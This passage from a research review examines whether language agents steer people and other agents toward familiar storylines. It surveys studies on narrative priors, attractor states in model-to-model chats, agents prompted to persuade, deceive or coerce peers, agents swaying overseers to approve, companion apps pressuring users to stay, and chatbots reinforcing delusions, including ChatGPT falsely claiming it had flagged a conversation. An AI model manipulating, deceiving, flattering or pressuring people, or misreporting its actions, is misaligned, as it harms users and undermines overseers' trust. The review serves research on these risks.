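where $C$ is the conversation so far, $T$ is the guidance, $\hat{A}$ is the check the player model predicts, and $A(I)$ is the check that matches the intention $I$.

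Compared with the best model that had no intentions or player model, the trained model produced almost three times as many responses that were fluent, fitted the story and prompted the intended action. But its language became less fluent, and no one played a game with it. Instead, annotators read each response and wrote down the check they thought a player would make. The results therefore show that readers could tell which action the guidance was meant to prompt, but not that players would take it.

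The inferred intentions are also doubtful, because GPT-3 was given the player's reaction before it inferred what the game master wanted. It probably labeled some reactions as intended when the game master hadn't expected them. The model may have learned which words tend to come before which actions without learning much about what human game masters were trying to achieve, but the link between words and actions is still the useful part for steering.

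Zhou and colleagues note that they didn't separate subtle guidance from direct instructions, which they call railroading, and the reward treats the two alike. In one published example, the human game master had told a player that some nearby houses seemed truly empty. The trained model, with the intention of getting him to investigate, wrote that he could investigate the houses he had passed if he wanted to learn more. The suggestion is blunt, but the player can see what the game master is suggesting.

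The reward doesn't require guidance to be visible, true or good for the player. If the model predicted that Ben would apologise on hearing that Ana had cried all night, telling him so would earn the full reward whether or not it was true. Unlike Yu and Riedl's manager, which could only choose between lines a person had written, this model writes its own. Zhou and colleagues suggest using the method in general chatbots, for example to advise on a user's problem, and also say that the intentions of AI models need close monitoring and regulation.

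### Protecting the plot and forgetting the player

A director also has to remember what has happened. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) turned 100 film synopses into games, each with a list of established facts and a set of commitments, for example that a betrayal must come after an alliance. An AI player tried to skip ahead or otherwise break the story, and an AI checker ended the game at the first contradiction. The best of six models, GPT-5.2, got through 20 turns in 42% of games. Stronger models have since come out, so this rate is probably out of date.

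The checker also looked for responses that ignored the player. A narrator could block an action as long as it acknowledged the attempt and explained the result. In one failure, the player set off a self-destruct sequence and the story continued as if nothing had happened. In another, the player identified a suspect, and the narrator then claimed the suspect had never been at the scene. The player would find it hard to tell this from railroading, even if the model had just lost track.

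Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a memory system that summarises earlier events. The share of games with a broken plot commitment fell from 26% to 4%, but the share in which the narrator failed to respond properly to the player rose from 13% to 38%. They suggest that the summaries left out details of what the player had done. If so, a system can get better at keeping to the author's plot by losing details of the player's actions, and a benchmark that checked only the plot would show an improvement.

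### What human players felt

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction*, ran the largest of these experiments with human players. They randomly assigned 130 people to two versions of a game about a new student who organises a campus festival. In one version, players typed freely and GPT-4.1-mini wrote the characters' replies. In the other, they chose from preset options and got scripted replies.

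Players who typed freely felt more autonomous afterwards (an average of 5.74 against 5.07). They also found the game more mentally demanding and harder to use, and they trusted it less. Overall enjoyment didn't differ significantly (5.65 against 5.82). The experiment can't separate the effect of typing from the effect of generated replies, since every player had both or neither.

The game had no director to tell players about, and the study measured only perceived agency. But both versions had the same tasks in the same order and the same rules for progressing. Players who typed freely could say more, and they felt freer even though they had no more control over the order of events. A director could benefit from this, because a player who can type anything may not notice how little the plot responds.

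Some players still wanted more guidance when they could type free text. When Hsu and colleagues asked what could be improved, 14 of the 65 players in the language-model group wanted more prompts and guidance. They resemble the beginners in *Anchorhead* who were grateful for hints. They also asked for help openly, whereas a hidden director can guide players without being asked.

Wu and colleagues tested their reflection step with ten volunteers and ten AI players. It raised the score for the player's influence on the story from 3.5 to 4.0 out of 5, and the score for how well characters responded to the player's intentions from 3.3 to 4.0. Annotators gave these scores, so the scores don't measure what the players felt or what would have happened if the players had acted differently. Wu and colleagues don't report whether the volunteers knew that a director was adjusting the plot.

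The evidence on Elsewise comes from 12 authors who wrote stories and watched simulated players go through them. The authors became better at anticipating what players would experience, and they rated how much agency their stories offered. The study included no human players, so it did not test whether players would agree with those ratings.

The Open-Theatre toolkit includes a monitor that shows players the current script, the characters' motivations and the system's prompts while they play. For example, a player could see that a character, Masako, is supposed to hand out towels, and decide whether to let her. Xu and colleagues tested the toolkit only with AI players, so their tests don't show whether people would use the monitor or prefer not to know what is planned.

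## Do language agents push situations toward familiar stories unprompted?

The evidence that language agents push situations toward familiar stories unprompted is indirect. Language models act differently when the same task is presented with a different story, and they reuse the same few plots when they write fiction. Conversations between two models also drift toward recurring themes. These findings make it plausible that an agent would push people toward a familiar ending that nobody asked for, but none of the studies tested this.

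### Where a preferred storyline comes from

An agent may favour a storyline because a prompt tells it to, because its training rewarded it, or because the storyline is common in the text it learned from. The directors in IBSEN and Open-Theatre follow plots from a prompt. In the flatmates' chat, the prompt might ask the assistant to keep the household friendly. Without that instruction, the assistant might still favour an apology because human raters preferred replies that calmed people down and training made such replies more likely. It might also do so because it learned from many novels, scripts and advice columns in which friends quarrel and then make up.

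The influence of the pretraining text is the hardest to isolate. Developers first train a language model to predict a large body of writing (pretraining), then train it further to behave as an assistant (post-training). To find out what the model absorbed from the writing alone, researchers would have to leave the ending out of the prompt and compare the model before and after post-training.

To show steering, a study would need to include other participants and record how the same situation ends when the agent is absent or treats it as a different kind of story. If a participant would have apologised anyway, an agent that expected the apology only predicted it.

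### One investigation told as three stories

Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, changed the story around a task while keeping the decisions the same. They built three text games: a student investigates a disease outbreak on a tropical island, a support engineer tracks down a computer fault, and a detective solves a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion. Every game has four stages that run from classifying the problem to resolving it. At each turn, the agent can read a document, talk to a character, run a test or move somewhere else, and it can use each source of information only once per stage.

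The prompt also gave each agent one of ten personas, or short personality descriptions, such as a careful reader who checks key facts. Three models played seven scenarios of each game three times with every persona, for a total of 1,890 sessions.

For each type of action, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in the agents' behaviour each factor explained:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

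Here $SS_{\text{total}}$ measures the spread of the results around the overall average, and $SS_{\text{factor}}$ is the part of that spread that lies between stories or between personas. For reading, talking and testing, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much variation as the persona. The difference was less clear for moving around, and in one model the persona explained slightly more.

All three models read most in the computer game, talked most in the disease game and tested most in the mansion game. GPT-4o, for example, spent 58% of its actions reading in the computer game but 24% in the disease game. Wang and colleagues call this a narrative prior, a tendency triggered by a task's story framing and not explained by its decision structure. They suggest that it reflects stereotypes in the training text, where medicine goes with consultation, computing with documentation and crime with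 forensic tests. Their guess is reasonable, but they didn't examine the training text.

If the agents were adapting sensibly to each game, the action that a story encourages should correlate with success. The table gives this correlation.

| Game | Action the story encourages | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer fault | Reading | +0.35 | +0.32 | +0.34 |
| Disease | Talking | +0.18 | −0.29 | −0.13 |
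| Mansion theft | Testing | −0.14 | +0.04 | −0.25 |

Reading was correlated with success in the computer game, so it may be a sensible habit. Results in the other two games are mixed: four of the six correlations are negative, three of them significantly, but Llama did slightly better when it talked more. The paper's abstract is therefore a little too strong in describing the priors as negatively associated with success in two of the three games. The correlations also can't show that talking caused the failures, since an agent that is already lost may talk to more people.

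Further experiments with GPT-4o add evidence that the story affects behaviour. When Wang and colleagues replaced the words for the actions with codes such as ACTION_ALPHA, talking in the disease game rose from 31% to 52%, so the verbs alone weren't responsible. Direct orders to spend at least 60% of actions on one type changed behaviour by different amounts in different stories, and an order to test more had no effect in the mansion game. They also predicted that a fourth game, set in a professional kitchen, would produce more talking than the average of the first three. It did, at 21% against 18%, but the average was easy to beat because the computer game, at 6%, lowers it.

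Personas carried over between stories best when they named a concrete action. Rewriting the persona "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion" in abstract terms such as "dialogic sense-making" removed nearly all of its consistency across the games.

The experiment used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, from 2024, and GPT-OSS, from 2025, so the effect may be larger or smaller in the models of late 2026. More importantly, each game has a single agent, and its characters only provide information. The experiment therefore shows that a story changes how an agent investigates, but not that the agent moves anyone toward an ending. It suggests that the flatmates' assistant might act differently if its prompt described a falling-out between friends instead of a noise complaint, even with the same options, but it doesn't show whether Ben would act differently.

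### The plots that models repeat

Evidence about endings comes from stories that models write alone. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked gpt-4o-mini for 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. They requested a "1500 word potential Norwegian story", changing the nationality for each country.

Most of the stories have the same plot. The protagonist lives in or returns to a small town, finds its traditions fading or a developer threatening it, and solves the problem by organising a community event. In one Ghanaian story, the event is a festival with traditional dances. Some protagonists in the Indian stories want to leave their village to get an education, but many of them come back. Conflicts are minor, there is hardly any romance, and the endings favour reconciliation and stability.

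This looks like the sort of preference that would lead an assistant to push for an apology. But a request for a "Norwegian story" invites folklore and heritage, so the prompt may explain some of the sameness. The study also covers only one small model and can't separate the effects of its training text from those of post-training. Rettberg and Wigers think language models amplify common patterns in their training text, and they note that human-written stories are far more diverse.

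Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, found similar repetition without asking for national stories. In one example, a very short story by Kafka, a man asks a policeman the way to the station, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. GPT-4 wrote 100 continuations from the same opening, and none resembled Kafka's. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mentioned a bakery as a landmark.

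To measure this kind of repetition, Xu and colleagues cut a story into segments and had a model write many alternative continuations from different points. The echo score $p_{i,j}$ is the share of continuations written after segment $j$ that contain an event like the one in segment $i$. The uniqueness of segment $i$ is then

$$SG_i = \frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda^j \log p_{i,j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda^j}$$

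where $\lambda$ is less than 1, so that an echo counts for more if the model had seen less of the story. An event that turns up in half of all continuations scores about 0.7, and one that turns up in a hundredth of them scores about 4.6. Across 100 stories, GPT-4 and Llama 3 often repeated the same combinations of plot elements, and each model's stories also echoed the other's. They rarely reproduced events from the human-written stories.

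A model that writes alone controls every character, so nobody can refuse the ending it chooses. These studies show which stories models tend to write, but that tendency may not carry over to a chat with real people.

### Conversations that drift toward a theme

Conversations between models are closer to a shared situation, because each participant has to respond to the other. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported the best-known case in its 2025 system card for Claude 4, a document that describes the models and the tests the company ran on them. Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. By 30 turns, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or silence. Anthropic called this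 the "spiritual bliss" attractor state because conversations kept ending up there, although it hadn't intentionally trained the model to do this.

Claude also reached this state in about 13% of interactions within 50 turns in automated safety tests that gave it a task or a role. One of these interactions began with plans for a darknet network and ended with "The gateless gate stands open." However, when two copies in an open-ended conversation could stop at any time, they stopped after about seven turns, usually before anything spiritual happened. Much of the bliss may therefore have resulted from the experiment keeping them talking.

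When two copies of a later Claude model talk to each other, they drift toward different endings. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations ended in strings of celebratory emoji and affirmations, but none did from the 4.5 generation onward. In 57% of Claude Opus 4.6's conversations, the copies ended by exchanging single emoji. In 55% of Mythos Preview's, they ended up discussing why they couldn't end the conversation, coherently but in circles.

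Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, still found a bliss state in four of seven models, each from a different company. One of the four was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seems to contradict Anthropic's result, but the two teams probably counted different things. Anthropic looked for all-caps affirmations, infinity symbols and festive emoji, while Lopez-Sola and colleagues had a model sort conversations into phases and also counted quieter meditative talk.

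Other models have their own themes. The Alignment Forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes how GPT-5.2 turned open-ended conversations into work on frameworks and procedures. Even a conversation about climbing ended with two copies of the model repeating "Grades are local" to each other.

The post also tests OLMo, an open model, at several stages of post-training. One stage produced endless polite offers of help, and another produced fantasy fiction and programming tutorials. Late in reinforcement learning, four out of five conversations became meditative. These differences, along with those between generations of Claude, suggest that post-training strongly influences where conversations go. The themes are therefore weak evidence that the models are following storylines absorbed from text.

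Two copies of one model also can't show whether an agent can draw a different participant along. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, tested this by pairing different models in 20-turn debates on controversial topics. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers, so that similar replies lie close together. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the final replies of models A and B when each debates a copy of itself, and let $m_{A|B}$ be A's final reply when it debates B. The pull on A toward B is

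$$\alpha_{A|B} = \frac{(m_{A|B} - s_A) \cdot (s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A \rVert^2}$$

The pull $\alpha$ is 0 if A ends up no closer to B's usual style than when it debates itself, and 1 if it moves the whole distance in that direction. It averaged 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. The exact values are hard to interpret because random variation in $s_A$ affects both differences in the numerator and would push $\alpha$ above zero even if B had no influence.

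Claude Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and its partners did this more with Haiku than with copies of themselves. Some models softened their positions during the debates, while a GPT model assigned to oppose a claim became more supportive of it and Grok kept its position. Ko and Geiping show that models can change how their partners talk and sometimes what they argue, but the debates had no storyline toward which a model could steer its partner.

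The closest example of unprompted story-making with another participant is a simpler test in the Mythos Preview system card, in which the user repeatedly sends only the word "hi". After about seven confused replies, the model often starts a serial story and develops it over 50 to 100 turns, with climaxes at round numbers. In one story, eleven animals from "Hi-topia" go on a quest against a villain called Lord Bye-ron. The model often urges the user to play along ("Say it. I'm ready.") or to say something other than "hi". The test can't show whether these invitations work, because the user only ever sends "hi".

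### How an expectation could make itself come true

An agent can bring about an ending without planning it. Suppose the flatmates' assistant reads the quarrel as a reconciliation story and writes whichever message fits that story best. It might ask Ben if there is anything he'd like to say to Ana. That question makes the chat look a little more like a reconciliation story when the assistant writes its next message. If Ben takes the hint, the assistant's expectation comes true partly because the assistant acted on it.

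Parts of this argument are well supported. Models tend to reuse certain plots when they write alone, a story framing changes what an agent does, and an agent's own messages become part of the text it responds to. Small tendencies may also build up over a conversation, which is how Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) explains spiritual bliss. In Ko and Geiping's summary, each copy returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies. If a tendency grew by 10% with every message, it would be about 17 times as strong after 30 messages.

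It is still conjecture that a model's taste in fiction carries over to a real chat, and that the other participants go along with it. The drama managers' arithmetic shows how much depends on the other participants. Suppose Ben's apology, the mediator and Ben's departure each start with a 1/3 chance, and each conciliatory message multiplies the apology's coefficient by $k$. After $n$ messages, the chance of an apology is

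$$P = \frac{k^n}{k^n + 2}$$

If $k$ is 1.5, four messages raise the chance of the assistant's favourite ending from 33% to 72%. If Ben ignores them, $k$ is 1 and the chance stays at 33%. If he dislikes being pushed and $k$ is 0.8, the chance falls to 17%. None of these studies measured anything like $k$.

### Other explanations

Instructions could account for some of the drift. A prompt that gives two models complete freedom practically encourages them to talk about something profound. But instructions can't explain all of it, since Claude Opus 4 also reached the bliss state during assigned tasks. The Alignment Forum post describes an attempt to stop GPT-5.2's habit with a prompt that forbade frameworks, code and decision trees. The conversation started normally, but by turn 22 the model was building a branching decision procedure again.

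Helpfulness is a more serious alternative explanation. A model that has learned to be agreeable might encourage Ben to apologise even if it had never seen a story about friends making up. GPT-4's version of Kafka's policeman behaves much like a good assistant, and gpt-4o-mini's mild conflicts could also come from post-training.

In a rare comparison of a model before and after post-training, Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Before post-training, its answers were mostly within the human range. Afterwards, it rated the world as less good, less safe and less alive. Post-training can therefore greatly change a model's stated outlook, though here it made the outlook gloomier, which we would not expect from the cosy small-town stories.

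Researchers could use a story that usually ends badly to test whether an agent is being helpful or following a storyline absorbed from text. They could simulate the flatmates' quarrel with the same options but describe it to the assistant either as a rift between old friends or as the start of a revenge plot, without mentioning an ending. An agent that follows familiar stories should make the quarrel worse in the revenge version, while an agreeable one should try to make peace in both. Counting how often a simulated Ben apologises would show whether the assistant's messages change the ending.

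Agents may also follow stories only when a test reads like fiction. A diamond theft in a Victorian mansion is a stock plot, and a model that acts like a stock detective may just be playing the game as intended. The Claude 4 system card describes a related observation by Eleos AI, an outside group that interviewed Claude Opus 4 about its possible welfare. Small changes to the prompt could make the model adopt a narrative in which it had been hiding that it was a person, or largely dismiss the idea that it had any welfare.

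If the behaviour depends on such cues, experiments with obvious plots will overstate how common it is in ordinary use. The flatmates' situation could still trigger it, because two friends with a grievance and a helpful go-between are also a familiar way to begin a story.

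## How strongly can language agents steer people and each other outside games?

Language agents can strongly steer other agents when a prompt tells them to, and chatbots can change what people believe and do. But most studies of these effects tested argument, lying or emotional pressure without a storyline. Earlier researchers tested persuasion in interactive stories in much the same way. Long delusional conversations are the closest case to a story shared by a person and a model, but even there it is hard to tell how much the story itself contributed.

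### Two agents and one calendar

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested whether one language agent could get another to accept its preferred outcome. In their scheduling task, two assistants negotiate a meeting time on behalf of their users. The users prefer different slots, but one slot is acceptable to both. The agent under test scores 1 for its user's preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for an inconvenient one or no meeting.

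In the baseline runs, the researchers told both agents to represent their users accurately. In the other runs, they told one agent to get its user's preferred slot by persuasion, deception or coercion. Each condition had about 2,000 runs.

| Instruction | Preferred slot | Acceptable slot | No meeting | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 2.7% | 96.8% | 0% | 0.51 |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 28.7% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
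| Deceive | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% | 0.78 |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 1.8% | 44.7% | 0.54 |

Deception raised the score by about 0.28 once the analysis allowed for differences between pairs of models. Persuasion won the preferred slot far more often than fair negotiation did, but failed deals cancelled the gain. The result also depended heavily on the other agent. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was being persuaded, it offered a compromise in 94% of runs, but the persuading agent usually held out, and 62% of these negotiations ended with no meeting. Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 mini gave in much more often, Gemma 4 in 47% of runs and GPT-5.4 mini in 62%. A configuration mistake stopped the coercion runs after eight messages instead of twelve, so some of the failed runs might have reached a deal with more time.

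The persuading agent was told both to argue for its slot and to hold on to it. An agent that only repeated "Tuesday at ten" might also have won some of these negotiations, but the study didn't test this. The persuasion and deception prompts both told the agent to hold its slot, so comparing them better isolates the effect of permission to lie, which nearly doubled the agent's win rate.

The agents bargained over a calendar without using a storyline, and the results show what false information and stubbornness can achieve in a negotiation.

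### Two agents on one research project

The other peer setting is closer to a shared situation that develops over time. Two agents work on methods for training a strong model with help from a weaker one. They share files and a forum, and take turns for up to 16 sessions. Each starts with an assigned line of research. In the persuasion runs, one agent also has a hidden instruction to draw the other toward a different line of research, which it can do only through what it posts and how it presents its results. The prompt forbids it from making anything up.

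A grading model then read the other agent's work and rated, from 0 to 1, how far it had moved toward the hidden goal. Smith and colleagues counted a score of 0.5 or more as a change of direction. Persuasion raised the rate of such changes by 21 percentage points overall. The increase was more than 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to persuade a copy of itself, while several other models had little or no measurable effect. The increase was significant in 12 of the 23 pairs of models.

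Agents also seem to have more influence over longer interactions. In a pilot with one pair, the target changed direction in 20% of 15 runs that lasted 8 sessions, and in 64% of 207 runs that lasted 16. The short runs are too few for a precise comparison, but the difference is consistent with influence building up when an agent can return to the same point.

The 21 points measure persuasion in general, because the researchers didn't compare posts that described where a project was heading with posts that just argued for a method. That comparison would have been relevant here because such a description is a little like a storyline, in that it makes some next steps look natural and others look like detours.

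Smith and colleagues also tested three settings in which an agent needed an overseer's approval, and every model turned some rejections into approvals. In all five settings, the agents' prompts instructed them to exert influence, so the study measures their ability to do so rather than their inclination to try it unprompted.

### Unfamiliar partners and mixed motives

An agent that can sway one partner may still do badly in a group of strangers. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that tested agents in such groups. Twenty-five teams built agents for the Concordia library. The agents then faced scenarios they hadn't seen before and other characters whose strategies they didn't know. Merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, and friends tried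 to agree on a pub. Each character wanted something for itself but needed the others' cooperation to get it.

Agents scored 0.426 on average, where 1 is the best result theoretically possible. Only five did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational" agent. Before the contest, the organisers marked which skills they expected each scenario to require. Agents did worse in scenarios marked as requiring persuasion, negotiation or coordination, each of which lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion.

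Every team had to use Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, so the low scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The scoring is also a poor measure of steering because it rewards joint gains, so an agent that went along with a good plan could score as well as the one that persuaded everyone to adopt it. A game master narrates every scenario, but nobody varied the story to test whether that changed the outcome.

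### When several agents want different endings

Of these tests, the pub scenario comes closest to having several agents steer at once, since each friend wants the evening to end somewhere different. But the contest measured how well the group did and didn't record which agents influenced which. The scheduling and research experiments each had two agents, only one of which was told to influence the other. Smith, Guo and their colleagues say they didn't test influence that spreads or accumulates among many agents. So there is almost no evidence on which ending prevails when several agents push for different ones.

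The drama managers' arithmetic gives a rough idea of what could happen. Suppose Ana and Ben each have an assistant in the flat's group chat. Ben's favours an apology, Ana's favours a mediator, and all three endings start with a 1/3 chance. If each assistant sends four messages, and each message multiplies the coefficient of its favoured ending by 1.5, then the chance of an apology is

$$P = \frac{1.5^4}{1.5^4 + 1.5^4 + 1} \approx 0.455$$

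The mediator has the same chance, and the chance that Ben moves out falls from 33% to 9%. Neither assistant has argued against his moving out, but together they have made it unlikely. If moving out would suit both flatmates best, the disagreement between their assistants doesn't protect them from being steered away from it.

Two assistants built on the same model might also both favour an apology, and their eight messages would then raise its chance to 93%. Their agreement could look like two independent opinions to Ana and Ben.

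These numbers are based on the assumption that pushes simply add up. In every negotiation that failed in the scheduling experiment, the influencing agent held out for its preferred slot to the end. If both assistants did that, the chat might never reach an ending, and Ana and Ben would have to deal with their assistants' disagreement as well as their own.

### Chatbots that won't say goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, and many earn more when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined what six of these apps do when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a scripted goodbye.

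In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to a goodbye put emotional pressure on the user to stay, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The paper's abstract calls the goodbyes "real farewells", but software wrote the user's side of every conversation. The figures show how the apps respond to a goodbye after a short chat, but not how often their users encounter such pressure.

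De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the pressure works by having 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion's reply varied by group. After a neutral farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for another 16 seconds. After "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent an average of 3.6 more messages and stayed for another 98 seconds. After four other kinds of pressure, including pleading and a mimed grab of the user's arm, they sent an average of between 0.9 and 1.6 more messages.

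Because people were randomly assigned to different replies, this is good evidence that the replies caused them to stay, but not that they wanted to. Enjoyment explained none of the effect, while curiosity explained much of it when the reply promised one more thing. Anger helped explain the extra messages in every group that received a pressuring reply. In the continued chats that the researchers read, three-quarters of people repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely.

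The most effective reply works like a cliffhanger, the clearest use of a narrative device in any of these experiments. But people had to write back to hear the withheld remark, so the design itself accounts for some of the extra messages. A cliffhanger also doesn't need a plot. The arm-grabbing reply was more of a dramatic scene, and it produced less than half as many messages and the most complaints. Curiosity about the withheld remark probably prompted more of the messages than any story about Jessie did.

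### Hidden goals in a conversation about money, health or policy

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested effects on more important decisions than when to close an app. Their nine studies at Google DeepMind involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Two groups discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to favour one side. One group's prompt also included instructions to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, while the other's gave only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards.

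Afterwards, participants reported their views again and could act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. At the end, the researchers told them that the petition and the products were fictitious.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue when the prompt asked for such cues, and 8.8% did when it gave only the goal. The lower figure is more relevant to steering in ordinary use, because the prompt hadn't asked the model to frighten people or make them feel guilty.

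The effects on participants varied a lot by topic:

- In finance, both versions of the model changed beliefs and monetary decisions more than the cards did. The version told to manipulate was better at strengthening beliefs people already leaned toward, but no better at reversing them.
- On public policy, both versions did better than the cards on most measures, with no significant difference between them.
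- In health, the version with only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening existing beliefs. The version told to manipulate reversed more people's preferences than either alternative.

More cues didn't reliably produce more influence. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, but the model may have used them when a participant was already resisting, so the correlation doesn't show that such appeals backfire.

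Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because it counts every change of belief or behaviour, including changes that followed a sound argument. The experiments tested persuasion in general. Participants chatted about a single decision, sometimes for as few as five exchanges, and no condition told them a story about themselves or where events were heading. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US on most measures, so an average over all participants would hide this variation.

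### What happens in ordinary conversations

Experiments with hidden instructions can't show how often a model distorts people's beliefs or choices in everyday use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. So that people didn't have to read private chats, they used Claude models as classifiers to find conversations that could lead a user to false beliefs, to value judgments that weren't really their own, or to actions that didn't fit their values. They call this disempowerment.

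A severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, a rate that would amount to about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%, a figure that also includes conversations with only a moderate potential. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

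The model rarely invented facts. More often, a user asked it to confirm a belief, it did, and the user built on the answer. In most of the conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, the problem grew over time. Some of these conversations did have a storyline. In one group, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and the model treated ordinary coincidences as proof, so each exchange added another conspirator or clue. But the study doesn't separate the effect of the storyline from the effect of the model's agreement, which could be enough to distort beliefs on its own.

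Another group of conversations resembles the flatmates' case. Users asked the model what to say to a partner or relative, and it wrote complete messages, sometimes with instructions on when to send them. In roughly 50 instances, users sent what the model had written or coached them to write, and many regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". If Ben sent an apology that his assistant had written, Ana would be making up with him over words he might not recognise as his own, though he would at least have invited the steering. The researchers didn't check whether the scripts tended toward particular endings, such as reconciliation or a breakup, which would directly test for preferred storylines.

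The true rates may be higher, since someone who regrets sending a message may never come back to say so. The classifiers can also be wrong in either direction. Users are not very reliable judges either, since in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average.

### Allan Brooks and the formula

The best-known case of a person and a chatbot building a storyline together involves Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto. The New York Times reported it in August 2025. According to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of that report, Brooks talked with ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days in May 2025 and came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam.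 He had no history of mental illness.

According to an account published by Michigan Public (2026), Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT started with a question about pi and led to a discussion of mathematics and reality. ChatGPT soon told him that he was creating a new framework. He had doubts and asked for a reality check more than 50 times, but ChatGPT kept reassuring him that the discovery was real.

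This case has much more of a plot than the experiments do. Brooks had a role as the unknown amateur who sees what the experts missed, the stakes kept rising, and he always had to do something next. ChatGPT also reported events that hadn't happened. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyzed the transcript and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI, according to Fortune (Nolan, 2025).

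Unlike a game master, ChatGPT couldn't make an event real by saying it had happened. But Brooks couldn't see that nothing had been sent, so he could take the false report as the next event in the story.

Nolan also reports that a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, eventually helped him give up the belief. One case can't prove much, but this one suggests that the belief depended partly on a chatbot that kept confirming it. The OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes ChatGPT's role as "pivotal". That judgment is based on the press coverage, so it adds no independent evidence about whether ChatGPT was leading him or he was leading it.

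### Who drove the plot?

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) later studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had similar experiences. Many of the messages came through a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. Where the model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o. A language model labelled each message, and the researchers checked samples of the labels.

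The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot sent it. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed in the conversation may have been more likely to become romantic.

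The chatbots clearly took part in building these stories. But the sample includes only people who came to harm, and Moore and colleagues left out logs with no sign of delusions. Without ordinary long conversations for comparison, the percentages can't show whether flattery or talk of sentience led to the harm.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from 19 people in a similar dataset to ask who influenced whom. They labelled each message as delusional or not, and left out statements that were clearly fiction, hypothetical or a joke. Their statistical model estimates the chance $P$ that the next message from a given speaker is delusional:

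$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta_{\text{own}}\, z_{\text{own}} + \beta_{\text{other}}\, z_{\text{other}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the speaker's baseline, $z_{\text{own}}$ is the lingering effect of the speaker's own earlier delusional messages, and $z_{\text{other}}$ is the lingering effect of the other party's. Each $z$ rises with a new delusional message and then fades at a constant rate. The $\beta$ coefficients weight each effect. The half-life in the table is the number of turns the affected speaker takes before an effect halves.

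| Influence | Strength ($\beta$) | Half-life in turns |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |

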